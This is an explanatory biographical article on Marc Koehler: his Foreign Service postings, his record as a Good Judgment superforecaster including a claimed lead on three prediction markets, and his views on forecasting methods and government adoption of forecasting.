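# Marc Koehler: US diplomat, superforecaster and Good Judgment executive

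## Who is Marc Koehler, and what did he do as a US diplomat?

Marc Koehler is a former US diplomat who became a superforecaster and then an executive at a forecasting company. He began in the Foreign Service, the corps of career diplomats who staff the State Department and its embassies. Superforecasters ranked among the most accurate forecasters of world events in the Good Judgment Project, a university research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. The team won the ACE tournament, a forecasting contest that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. By January 2019, Koehler was a vice president at Good Judgment Inc., which was founded after the project and sells forecasts and forecasting training. The company has also listed him as a special advisor.

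"Superforecaster" began as a research label. Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster himself, told the podcast Policy Prompt that IARPA wanted to know whether anyone could forecast geopolitical questions, because it had found few people who were good at it. Tetlock and Mellers gave the name to the entrants who forecast consistently well. According to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, the researchers then put them in teams together. Good Judgment Inc. now uses the word as a trademark.

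Most of what is public about Koehler's years as a diplomat comes from one paragraph of show notes for NonProphets' *Ep. 69* (2019), a podcast interview recorded on January 4, 2019. The hosts list eleven postings, without years, ranks or duties, and then the interview's topics with their start times. His views on those topics are in the audio. Show notes like these usually rely on what the guest has told the hosts, so the list of postings is probably their summary of Koehler's own account.

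### The postings

Koehler worked in Washington at the State Department, the Pentagon, the National Security Council, the White House Situation Room and the Office of the Vice President. He also served in China, Taiwan, South Korea, Nepal, Hong Kong and Sweden.

Four of those six foreign postings were in East Asia, and a fifth was in Nepal, which borders China. Koehler specialized in the region, and Sweden was the only exception. The posting in Taiwan would not have been at an embassy, because the United States has had none there since it recognized Beijing in 1979. Its diplomats there work through the American Institute in Taiwan, a nominally private body. Twenty-three of the interview's first sixty minutes also cover North Korea, China and Taiwan, including Kim Jong-un, the chance of a new crisis in the Taiwan Strait, and the "Thucydides trap", the idea that a rising power and the power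 it threatens to displace tend to go to war.

In Washington, a diplomat at the State Department often works on a country desk, reading the embassy's reports, drafting instructions for it and preparing senior officials for meetings. In the Situation Room, a round-the-clock watch center, duty officers on loan from other agencies sift cables and intelligence and decide what is urgent enough to wake someone for. National Security Council staff coordinate between departments by calling meetings, circulating papers and trying to get an agreed recommendation to the president. Diplomats at the Pentagon mostly give military planners political advice.

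These are the usual duties, and no public source describes Koehler's own. The closest source is a two-minute segment of the NonProphets interview about the Pentagon's Joint Staff, which supports the country's senior military officers, and its Office of Net Assessment, a small unit that compares the long-run military strength of the United States and its rivals. Koehler may have worked in both offices, or in one of them with the other.

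### In Cheney's office

Koehler's posting in the vice president's office is the only one of his Washington postings that can be roughly dated. In the interview, he talked about working with Vice President Dick Cheney and Lewis "Scooter" Libby, Cheney's chief of staff and top national security adviser. Cheney took office in January 2001 and Libby resigned in October 2005, so Koehler worked with them sometime between those dates, possibly for only a few months.

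Koehler would not have been the only career diplomat on Cheney's staff. *Vice Squad*, an openly hostile article about Cheney's office in The American Prospect, lists Eric Edelman and Victoria Nuland among his national security advisers, and both were career Foreign Service officers. The article therefore overstates how much the office changed after 2001. It says Libby picked the staff by hand from conservative think tanks and from loyalists in Washington law firms, whereas Leon Fuerth, who ran the equivalent staff for Al Gore, Cheney's predecessor, recalled that everyone under him came on loan from a federal agency. Koehler is not among the some twenty Cheney aides the article names, but this is only weak evidence that he didn't work there, because Cheney's press staff refused to disclose who worked in the office or what their titles were.

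East Asia was one of the subjects on which Cheney's office fought hardest. Larry Wilkerson, a senior aide to Secretary of State Colin Powell, told The American Prospect that discussion in interagency meetings stopped once Stephen Yates, one of Cheney's two main Asia advisers, indicated that the vice president disliked an option. People who helped plan a trip to North Korea by the US envoy Christopher Hill in the fall of 2005 said that Cheney's staff had blocked it. Yates thought the talk of the office as a shadow National Security Council was exaggerated, because ten or fifteen people could hardly do the work of one or two hundred. An East Asia specialist in that office would have seen these disputes up close, but whether Koehler took a side is unknown.

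### The reactor in Syria

About three minutes of the interview, labelled "when the truth is not wanted", cover a plutonium reactor that North Korea helped Syria build.

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. The US government would not officially say what the building was until April 2008, when intelligence officials told Congress and the press that it was a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. They said its design was close to that of the reactor at Yongbyon, where North Korea made plutonium for its bombs. Syria denied this. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor.

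The label doesn't specify who did not want the truth. It could plausibly mean Washington. The Bush administration was then negotiating the closure of Yongbyon, and a deal with North Korea became harder to defend once the country was known to have exported a reactor. But the phrase could as easily refer to intelligence that somebody ignored before 2007, and only the recording can settle which is meant.

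Koehler's connection to the affair is just as uncertain. The bombing and the briefing both came after his work with Libby, which ended by October 2005, and before he arrived in Stockholm in August 2008. He was presumably in government service throughout, quite possibly in a job that dealt with North Korea, but no source gives him a role in the episode. He may have handled the matter himself or watched it from another office.

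### Stockholm

Koehler's posting to Sweden is the one that an official document confirms. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of Embassy Stockholm, Sweden* (2011) lists Marc D. Koehler as chief of the embassy's political section, with an arrival date of August 2008. The evidence that he is the later forecaster is the matching name, employer and country. Because the name is not especially common, a mix-up is unlikely.

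A State Department directory, *Key Officers of Foreign Posts* (2008), still listed Casey Christensen as Stockholm's political officer on September 15, 2008, a month after Koehler's recorded arrival. The directory was most likely out of date. It generally lists one name for each function at each post, so a junior officer in a large section would not appear, which helps explain why Koehler's earlier tours are hard to trace. No dated document has surfaced for the nine postings other than Sweden and the vice president's office.

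Three leaked embassy cables from April 2009 to February 2010 name Koehler as the classifying officer, the official who decided that the text was confidential. Two of them give his title as political counselor, the usual term for the head of a political section. He did not necessarily write the cables he classified, and in two of the three, other political officers held the conversations. The third, U.S. Embassy Stockholm's *Swedes Welcome Afghanistan and Pakistan White Paper, Indicate Willingness to Do More* (2009), records that the political counselor personally delivered a US policy paper to the Swedes, along with American points for the coming NATO and US–EU summits.

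The other two cables concern Iran. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad spoke at the UN General Assembly in September 2009, when Sweden held the rotating presidency of the European Union. The next day, the Swedish foreign ministry's Iran desk officer confirmed to an embassy officer that Sweden had not joined a walkout. U.S. Embassy Stockholm's *We Look Uncoordinated* (2009) reported this to Washington, and its title comes from the Swedes' embarrassed assessment of Europe's behavior.

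Much of a political section's work is finding out what a government will do next from people who may not know themselves, and sometimes there was little to report. U.S. Embassy Stockholm's *Sweden FM Bildt's Exchanges with Iranian FM Mottaki* (2010) is an example. Sweden's foreign minister, Carl Bildt, had met his Iranian counterpart in Munich on February 5, but six days later Bildt's own staff still had no account of what they had discussed. The exasperated desk officer suggested that Secretary of State Hillary Clinton telephone Bildt and ask. Bildt opposed separate EU sanctions on Iran and was about to hold a strategy review on the country, so the embassy asked Washington for new guidance to deliver before the review.

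The inspectors, who visited in October 2010, found that Koehler's section led on some of the embassy's highest priorities. It followed the Swedish debate about keeping troops in Afghanistan and talked regularly with ministries and legislators about the legal basis for the deployment. It wrote a series of analyses of Sweden's Muslim minorities and government policy toward them, then used these to plan the embassy's outreach. It covered the September 2010 election, in which the nativist Sweden Democrats entered parliament for the first time, and explained the right's strong showing to readers in Washington. It also tracked new counterterrorism laws and worked with the US embassies in Oslo and Helsinki on Nordic defense cooperation and internet freedom.

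The State Department Office of Inspector General found that those readers universally praised the reporting of both the political and economic sections, especially on elections, the Afghan deployment and regional affairs. But both sections were working at the limit of their capacity, and the political section depended on a temporary associate for its core work on Muslim communities and internet freedom. The two sections met to coordinate less often than they had in 2003, although their duties overlapped on Iran sanctions, terrorist financing and sensitive technology. Neither kept its files according to department rules. The inspectors recommended merging the two sections.

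The inspectors assessed the section favorably, and Koehler, who had run it for two years, presumably deserves some of the credit, although they did not assess him by name. They asked people who read the section's cables whether the cables were useful, but did not check how often its expectations about Swedish politics had come true. A diplomat could do very well by that standard while forecasting poorly, or forecast well and do poorly by it.

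The inspectors expected a large turnover in the section, with both the counselor and the deputy leaving. If Koehler served a three-year tour, as is common at such posts, he left Stockholm in the summer of 2011. That year, IARPA opened a tournament that scored forecasts against outcomes.

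## How did Koehler become a superforecaster, and how strong is the evidence of his record?

No public source records when Koehler joined the Good Judgment Project or how he heard of it. The project's method of turning volunteers into superforecasters is much better documented, and it limits how late he could have joined.

### From volunteer to superforecaster

Five university-led research groups competed in the ACE tournament. IARPA posed 100 to 150 questions a year, and each group could recruit anyone and combine their answers in any way it liked. *Bias, Information, Noise* gives the example of a question about whether China would seize the Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea, before January 1, 2014.

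According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), the project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centers, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. In the first season, from September 2011 to April 2012, the project randomly assigned them to receive training in probabilistic reasoning, training in building scenarios, or no training. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see what others believed, or to work in teams of about fifteen.

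The project measured their accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible outcome and the result, counted as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08 if the event happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.50 either way. In the second season the best forecaster scored 0.14, and someone guessing at random would have scored 0.53, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019).

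Volunteers got $150 for answering enough questions, regardless of accuracy, and competed for a place on leaderboards that showed the top 20 scores, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015). After each season the project named the top 2% superforecasters. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports 3,000 to 4,000 volunteers in each of the first two years, so this came to 60 to 80 people a season. The new superforecasters spent the next season in teams of ten to fifteen. Mellers told the magazine that this "was like putting these people on steroids." Team members shared articles and criticized each other's reasoning.

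Warren Hatch, who worked on Wall Street and had found an invitation on Tetlock's website, told Popular Science that some of his better teammates disappeared. He later learned that the project had promoted them. He started to copy their habits, explaining his forecasts in comments and revising them as news came in, and was invited to join them in the second year.

Koehler presumably went through the same selection. The only evidence of when comes from a forum post for Good Judgment Inc., apparently from the spring of 2022, in which Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler wrote that superforecasters had no prediction market of their own until the tournament's fourth and last year. If Koehler traded in that market, he had probably made the top 2% by the end of the third season, in the spring of 2014, and so had joined by 2013. He could have started as early as 2011, the year he probably left Stockholm.

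His years as a diplomat would have helped his forecasting, but only to a limited extent. Mellers and colleagues found that political knowledge predicted accuracy, but so did cognitive ability, open-mindedness, training, teamwork, time spent deliberating and how often people updated their forecasts.

### What the title is worth

Someone will finish in the top 2% of any contest, even one decided by coin flips. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) points out that the project gave a name to the people above a cutoff in a ranking, which is different from discovering a distinct kind of person. *Bayesian ranking and selection* (2022) calculates that in the worst case, where all the volunteers were equally talented, 98% of the people selected would not have belonged in the true top 2%.

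The same volunteers kept doing well, which shows that some were more talented than others. According to Kokotajlo, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with about 2% expected by chance. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next was 0.65. The project's own paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that superforecasters as a group did not fall back toward the average in either of two successive years. Some of this was the effect of the teams, because the project gave people better colleagues when it named them superforecasters. But 70% is so far from 2% that skill must have played a large part.

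So if Koehler was a superforecaster, he was very probably good at forecasting, but it is much harder to tell who is best among good forecasters. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares a perfect forecaster, who knows the true probability of every event, with one whose probabilities are always off by ten percentage points. The worse forecaster still gets the better Brier score 16% of the time over 100 questions, and 2% of the time over 400. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulated contests among 300 people of varying ability and found that biased forecasters sometimes won because events happened to match their biases. Both results matter when judging the most striking claim about Koehler, that he came first in three places at once.

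### First on three markets

According to NonProphets' show notes, Koehler was once the top forecaster on three prediction markets at the same time: the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), the Good Judgment Project's superforecaster market and Hypermind, a commercial market. The notes don't give the date or how long he led. No other source for the claim has surfaced, and it probably came from Koehler, like the list of his postings. One of the podcast's hosts, Robert de Neufville, was also a superforecaster and might have noticed an exaggeration, but that is weaker evidence than a check of the leaderboards would be.

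The ICPM ran on the US government's classified network, so only people with security clearances could use it. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) explains how it worked. Participants traded contracts on events such as a North Korean nuclear test by a given date. If a contract pays $1 in the event of a test, a price of $0.60 implies a roughly 60% chance of one. The ICPM used points instead of dollars to avoid conflicts of interest.

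The dates are consistent with Koehler's triple lead. The ICPM opened in 2010 and its funding ran out in 2020. Hypermind appears to have opened in 2014. The superforecaster market existed only in the tournament's last season, which ended in June 2015, so the triple lead would have to fall between mid-2014 and that month, unless the show notes use the project's name loosely for a later market run by the company. Koehler would also have needed a clearance at the time, which suggests that he was still working for the government or as a contractor.

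No known public leaderboard from that season names him. The project's part of the claim might still be checkable, because its data are in a public archive at Harvard. *Prediction Market Analysis for Accuracy* (Wolfram, 2020) used them to study the project's markets. Such files normally identify traders by number, so anyone checking would need to know Koehler's. The ICPM's rankings would be on a classified network, and no ranking from Hypermind has turned up.

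The number of rivals is also uncertain. Samotin and colleagues report that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on the ICPM over its lifetime, but far fewer would have been active in any one season. The superforecaster market drew on at most about 240 people, from three yearly intakes of 60 to 80, and some of them had dropped out or worked in teams instead. Hypermind's size at the time is unknown.

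### Profit is not accuracy

Even a surviving leaderboard would not show that Koehler had the best Brier score. Forecasting polls rank people by Brier score, but prediction markets rank them by earnings (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), and a forecaster can rank differently on the two measures.

Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays one dollar if an event happens. Ann thinks the event is 80% likely and buys 100 contracts, while Ben thinks it is 65% likely and buys 1,000. The event happens. Ann makes 40 dollars and Ben makes 400, although Ben's forecast was worse, with a Brier score of 0.245 against Ann's 0.08. Carol also thinks the event is 80% likely, but she arrives after the price has risen to 80 cents, so she has no reason to buy and earns nothing for a forecast as accurate as Ann's.

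A trader gets to the top of a market by spotting wrong prices before others do and betting heavily. This takes good judgment and usually some luck on large bets. In a market of hundreds, the leader at any given moment is likely to have been both skilled and lucky.

As an illustration with invented but plausible numbers, suppose the superforecaster market had 100 traders and the others had 500 each, all equally able. If results in the three markets were independent, the chance that one particular person, such as Koehler, would lead all three by luck alone would be 1 in 100 × 500 × 500, or 1 in 25 million.

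But the results would not have been independent. In the third season, 139 of the project's 161 questions also ran on the ICPM, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, and the fourth was probably similar. Someone who made the same bets in all three markets could lead them all through one lucky streak. In the extreme case, if that person's results were identical in each market, they would only have to beat the other 1,097 traders once, which has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of happening by luck. If 20 people traded in all three, the chance that one of them would do it is about 1 in 50. Koehler is also described in the show notes only as leading all three at the same time. That could have been for a single week in the middle of a season, and each week is another chance for it to happen by luck.

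If the claim is true, luck alone could explain it, but probably doesn't. More likely, Koehler was an unusually good trader, even for a superforecaster. The claim would still be weak evidence that he was the most accurate superforecaster.

### Analysts with secrets against volunteers without

In a well-known comparison, Seth Goldstein, a program manager at IARPA, and colleagues scored the forecasts of the ICPM and the Good Judgment Project on 139 shared questions, which ran from the fall of 2013 to the early summer of 2014. The ICPM's traders could read classified intelligence, which the project's volunteers generally could not. The ICPM's average Brier score was 0.23 and that of the project's best method was 0.15, which makes that method 34.7% more accurate.

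The study did not test superforecasters separately, although its result is often retold as superforecasters beating intelligence analysts by 30%, including in Satopää's slides and Mellers's interview with Luckbox. The project's winning entry, an algorithm called All Surveys Logit, drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. It took their latest stated probabilities and gave more weight to people with better track records, more expertise and better test results. It then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%, because people who lean the same way on different evidence would be more confident if they could pool it, so their plain average is too cautious.

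Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler conceded the point about superforecasters and admitted that imprecise wording on their company's website had added to the confusion. They wrote that no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster did better than any individual analyst in that study. They also doubted that the 30% figure had come from the study. David Ignatius had published the figure in The Washington Post on November 1, 2013, when fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed.

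*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a research consultancy's review of the evidence, raises a more serious objection about how each side combined its forecasts (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022; the first two are forum names). The project also ran a prediction market for its volunteers, and in Goldstein's data this did about as well as the ICPM. A simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. The project did much better than the ICPM only when it used its algorithm, and nobody applied a similar algorithm to the analysts' forecasts. In *A Short Course in Superforecasting, Class II*, Tetlock (2015) said that pushing forecasts toward the extremes could make an ordinary crowd almost as good as superforecasters. The same adjustment might have improved the analysts' results a lot too.

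The reviewers also noted that Goldstein and colleagues chose the project's best method after seeing the results, which favors the project. This matters less because several of the project's other methods came within 2% of the best one.

Koehler's reported lead is more impressive because prices in the superforecaster market were about as accurate as the project's best algorithm, All Surveys Logit, so a trader had to find mistakes in those prices to make a profit. In the fourth year, Good Judgment's chief data scientist found no significant difference in accuracy between the market and the algorithm on the same questions.

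Goldstein's study leaves open how useful secret information is in forecasting. The comparison between the two markets is the fairest one available, because it holds the method roughly constant, and the analysts with access to secrets had no visible advantage in it. But the two groups differed in other ways. Christian Ruhl, who had co-written a white paper on government forecasting, pointed out in a comment on the consultancy's review that analysts tend to specialize, and that an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the ruble for fun. He also noted that classified markets have trouble attracting enough traders. These handicaps could have hidden a benefit from the secret information. It is also possible that the secrets made the analysts' forecasts worse, since people tend to trust information more when it is secret, whether or not it is better.

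The choice of questions also matters, because a tournament needs questions that anyone can eventually settle, and the press often already reports a good deal on these. Spies are more useful for finding out what a government is currently hiding. For example, skill with newspapers and base rates could not have replaced a source inside the building at al-Kibar in establishing whether Syria was building a reactor there in 2006.

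Koehler reportedly forecast on both the classified ICPM and open markets, but his record is weak evidence of how much access to secrets improves forecasts. His rivals on the ICPM also had clearances, so having one doesn't explain his lead there. On the open markets, even an official who carefully keeps secrets out of his forecasts can't forget what he has read. A proper test would give similar forecasters the same questions, let only some of them see the intelligence, and combine both groups' answers in the same way.

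## What has Koehler done at Good Judgment Inc., and what are his public views on forecasting?

By January 2019, Koehler was Good Judgment's vice president in charge of government relations and co-head of analytics, according to NonProphets. No source gives the date he joined. In the summer of 2020, *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020) and *How the Good Judgment Project's Superforecasters Use Data to Make Predictions* (Gossett, 2020) both quoted him as a vice president.

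He was a senior vice president soon afterwards, according to Good Judgment's undated announcement, *Future of Foresight webinar*. The announcement probably dates from the fall of 2020 or the following winter, because it describes an article in the November–December 2020 issue of Foreign Affairs as new, and Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) discussed that magazine's package on forecasting on October 14.

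Longterm Wiki's March 20, 2026 copy of Good Judgment's staff page, *Our Team*, lists Koehler as a special advisor, separate from the four-person management team. He had presumably left his executive post by then, but the date is unknown, and he may no longer be an advisor.

### What the company sells

Good Judgment mainly sells probability estimates. A client brings a topic, and staff help turn it into questions with definite answers. Superforecasters discuss the questions on a private platform and produce a first forecast within days. An algorithm combines their estimates and updates the result daily on a dashboard. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* puts the network at nearly 200 people, and Gossett reports that about 40 work on each task. The forecasters receive a share of the revenue, according to Law.

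The company also runs Good Judgment Open, a public site with more than 100,000 users, where clients can put questions to these users and the company looks for new superforecasters. It teaches workshops that last from two hours to a full day, and sets up private platforms for organizations that want their own staff to make forecasts. Some of its work is for the public benefit, such as the COVID-19 forecasts that the foundation Open Philanthropy contracted it to publish.

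Koehler's daily work is undocumented. At a company like this, government relations would mostly mean winning and keeping public agencies as clients, and analytics would mean scoring and combining forecasts. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, describes an example of what an agency might want. The State Department's narcotics bureau used the Good Judgment Project's tournament method to help decide how much to invest in technology for manually eradicating drug crops in Colombia. Koehler used to work for the State Department, but nothing connects him to this case.

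### What makes a good forecaster

The written record of Koehler's views consists mainly of the two interviews from 2020. When Gossett asked him what distinguishes superforecasters, Koehler named three traits. They tend to do well on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern. They practice what the psychologist Jonathan Baron calls actively open-minded thinking, which means looking for reasons they might be wrong instead of merely being willing to hear them. And when an answer pops into their heads, they stop to check it. Koehler thought this last habit was partly innate and partly learned.

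Here Koehler was mostly summarizing what the project's researchers had already published. Their findings are correlations, which help a company decide whom to recruit but are weaker evidence that adopting the habits will make someone a better forecaster.

Koehler also said that people who update "by little tiny steps" are more accurate than those who "fire and forget." Small updates help because the chance of an event happening before a deadline can fall gradually as the deadline approaches. Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire a 20% chance of collapsing within six months, and the risk is the same every day. If the ceasefire holds for three months, the chance of a collapse in the remaining three is 1 − √0.8, or about 11%. A careful forecaster will have lowered the estimate a fraction of a point at a time, while someone who never updated will still be at 20%. Most days bring no news that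 justifies a large change, but Koehler told Gossett that good forecasters are willing to reverse course completely when the information warrants it.

His explanation of why groups do well is less convincing. Errors "tend to be randomly distributed," he said, so one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. This is true when errors are independent. If 40 forecasters with independent errors are each typically off by 15 percentage points, their average is typically off by 15/√40, or about 2.4 points. But superforecasters read the same newspapers and one another's comments. If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.3, the average is typically off by 15 × √(0.3 + 0.7/40), or about 8.5 points, and recruiting more people hardly helps. Koehler was giving a journalist a short answer, and he surely knew that the company's algorithm does more than average the forecasts.

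### People, viruses and machines

Koehler's most distinctive claim was that smart forecasters who have read epidemiologists' models can improve on them once governments issue rules and people decide whether to obey. He told both journalists that the models are the best guide to how a virus moves through a herd.

As an example of success, Koehler gave Gossett a question from April 2020 about how many people in California would have died of COVID-19 by the end of June. Of five ranges, the superforecasters favored 3,900 to 19,000. Before the end of April, they gave that range a 50% chance, which they later raised. The count on June 30 was 6,082. If they had split the remaining 50% evenly among the other four ranges, their April forecast would have a Brier score of 0.31, compared with 0.80 for someone who gave every range 20%.

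That is a good score, but the question was probably not very hard. Gossett pointed out that the range was wide. California had also recorded roughly 2,000 deaths by the end of April and was adding about 70 a day, so a straight-line projection gives about 6,300 by the end of June. Testing Koehler's hypothesis would take many such questions, along with forecasts from the epidemiologists' models on the same ones.

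Another success in Law's article is more doubtful. In early February 2020 the superforecasters predicted that the world would report between 100,000 and 200,000 cases by March 20. The count passed 200,000 on March 19, so the forecast, as Law words it, narrowly missed, although it was far closer than most people's expectations at the time.

Michael Jackson, a researcher at the health organization Kaiser Permanente, told Law that superforecasters might anticipate events such as mass protests better than the usual viral models. But he called them a "black box," because nobody can examine their methods as reviewers examine a scientist's. This is a drawback for an official who has to defend a decision. It matters less for deciding whether to trust the forecasts, since anyone can score a long enough list of them without knowing how the forecasters made them.

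Koehler had similar doubts about machine learning. He told Gossett in July 2020 that its models "still have some distance to travel" before they could predict what people would do in complicated situations. No later statement by him on AI has surfaced, and the 2020 remark is weak evidence of what he thinks now.

By 2026 the dispute was over whether AI forecasters had caught up with superforecasters. ForecastBench, a benchmark that scores AI models on questions about future events, showed the two performing equally well. Good Judgment replied that nobody had yet held a like-for-like contest. Koehler has not publicly taken a position. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable. In a fair contest, both sides would get the same questions on the same day, and the superforecasters could confer and update their forecasts as they do for clients.

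### Turning a worry about Taiwan into a question

Koehler spent about seven minutes of the NonProphets interview on how to word questions, and about as long on how the US government should organize its forecasting. The show notes don't include his views on either topic, or on Kim Jong-un, China or Taiwan. But the general method of wording questions is well documented, and Taiwan is a good example to illustrate it.

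Forecasters use the clairvoyance test to check whether a question is clear enough to score. A question passes if someone who saw the future perfectly could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will there be a crisis over Taiwan?" fails because nobody could score an answer to it. Scoblic (2021), in *Managing Geopolitical Risks Through Strategic Foresight*, gives "Will I fall in love?" as an example that fails and "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" as one that passes.

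This version of the Taiwan question might come much closer to passing: "Between January 1 and June 30, 2027, will the armed forces or coast guard of the People's Republic of China board, seize or fire on a merchant ship within 50 nautical miles of the main island of Taiwan, according to Taiwan's defense ministry or at least two of Reuters, AP and AFP?"

Most of these words are there to prevent an argument later. "Main island" excludes Kinmen, which Taiwan governs but which is a few miles from the Chinese coast. China's coast guard boarded a Taiwanese tourist boat there in 2024. Naming the coast guard matters because China could start a blockade and call it law enforcement. Military exercises and radio warnings would not count. Real questions need the same care. One that Good Judgment Open hosted for a private workshop defined "territorial waters" as the sea within 12 nautical miles of the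 main island, and counted military drones but not balloons.

Small changes in wording can change the forecast a lot. The final crowd forecast on that question was 11% yes. In December 2025, the consensus on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was that there was only a 1% chance that China's military would invade, blockade or attack the main island within six months. A newspaper could accurately report either number as forecasters' view of the danger around Taiwan. The 11% also looks too high for a question that closed with the answer "no" on December 1, 2025. Some of the 156 forecasters had probably made a forecast and never updated it.

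A precise question can also be too narrow. If China fired missiles at a Taiwanese airfield but left shipping alone, the answer to the question about merchant ships would be "no," even though the crisis the client was worried about was happening.

### Joining forecasts to scenarios

In the webinar, Koehler, Tetlock and the foresight consultant Peter Scoblic discussed an approach meant to solve this problem. Planners write several plausible stories about the long-term future, then choose a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would suggest which story is coming true. Scoblic's 2021 slides, which do not mention Koehler, give four scenarios for China in 2050, called triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. The questions include whether China would control Itu Aba, a Taiwan-held island in the South China Sea, at the end of 2020, and whether China's economy would grow by more than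 10% in 2023.

A question is more useful when the probability of a "yes" differs more between the scenarios. Suppose a planner thinks "triumphant" and "stagnant" are equally likely, and gives growth above 10% a 10% chance in the first and a 1% chance in the second. A "yes" would make the triumphant scenario ten times as likely as the stagnant one, but a "no" would only lower the triumphant scenario's probability from 50% to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. The answer was "no", as almost everyone would have expected in either scenario, so the planner would have learned very little. A good cluster needs questions that could plausibly go either way.

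Good Judgment says the method can show which scenario is most likely to emerge, but Scoblic's slides describe scenarios as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. China could be both ascendant abroad and stagnant at home, or its future could fit none of the scenarios. The probabilities therefore need not add up to 100%, and a planner who assumes they do will be too confident. The method seems more useful for noticing failed assumptions than for ranking futures.

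### Why governments were slow to buy

Koehler's government work at the company overlapped with the last years of the ICPM, which lost its funding in 2020. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the agencies, took on the market and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that a research agency should not run a finished system. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that analysts had cited the market in 10 to 20 finished reports over its lifetime. That is about one citation for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts.

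The Good Judgment Project's methods did no better inside the government. The agencies circulated its training module, but none of the 25 people interviewed knew of any attempt to use forecasts from polls like the project's in a finished report.

Samotin and colleagues sorted the interviewees' explanations into five groups. Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews, policymakers' lack of interest in 56%, and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were in 48%. Only 8% said the tools were hard to use, and another 8% said they were hard to understand. One interviewee thought that middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. Another, a former analyst, had assumed that the market's users were "people who were bored" and had no actual job.

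These percentages are less reliable than they look. The researchers asked how to make new programs last, not directly why adoption had failed, and they counted an answer toward an explanation if any of the three saw a connection. A suggestion to find a powerful sponsor could therefore count as evidence of a lack of interest. The broad result is still believable, because the interviewees repeatedly named the same few obstacles and many of them had worked in the system.

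The interviewees' best argument against forecasting was that most big decisions do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. That is often true, but not always. Suppose being caught in an attack on an embassy is four times as bad as evacuating it. Evacuation is then worthwhile when the chance of an attack is above 25%, so it is justified at 40% but not at 20%. However, forecasters seldom know an official's threshold, and officials may not have worked it out themselves.

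Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, recommend including forecasts in ordinary intelligence reports and having analysts explain when they disagree. Their study shares an author and a key interview question with the one by Samotin and colleagues, and probably used many of the same 25 interviews, so it is not independent support for that study. Koehler is not among the interviewees Ciocca and colleagues name, although one is anonymous.

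Ciocca and colleagues suggest Britain's Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform for government staff, as a possible model. By April 2021, about a year after its launch, it had 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries. This shows that officials will take part if invited. But the ICPM had also attracted thousands of users, and Ciocca and colleagues give no figures for Cosmic Bazaar's accuracy or its effect on decisions.

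The United States tried again in February 2022 with INFER, a project run by a University of Maryland laboratory and the company Cultivate Labs. It opened with a public site for questions about science and technology, and its organizers planned two more platforms for government staff. Ciocca and colleagues asked their interviewees how likely it was that efforts to spread such methods across the US government would "succeed" in the next five to ten years. The average answer was 74%, but nobody will be able to score that forecast because the question did not define success.
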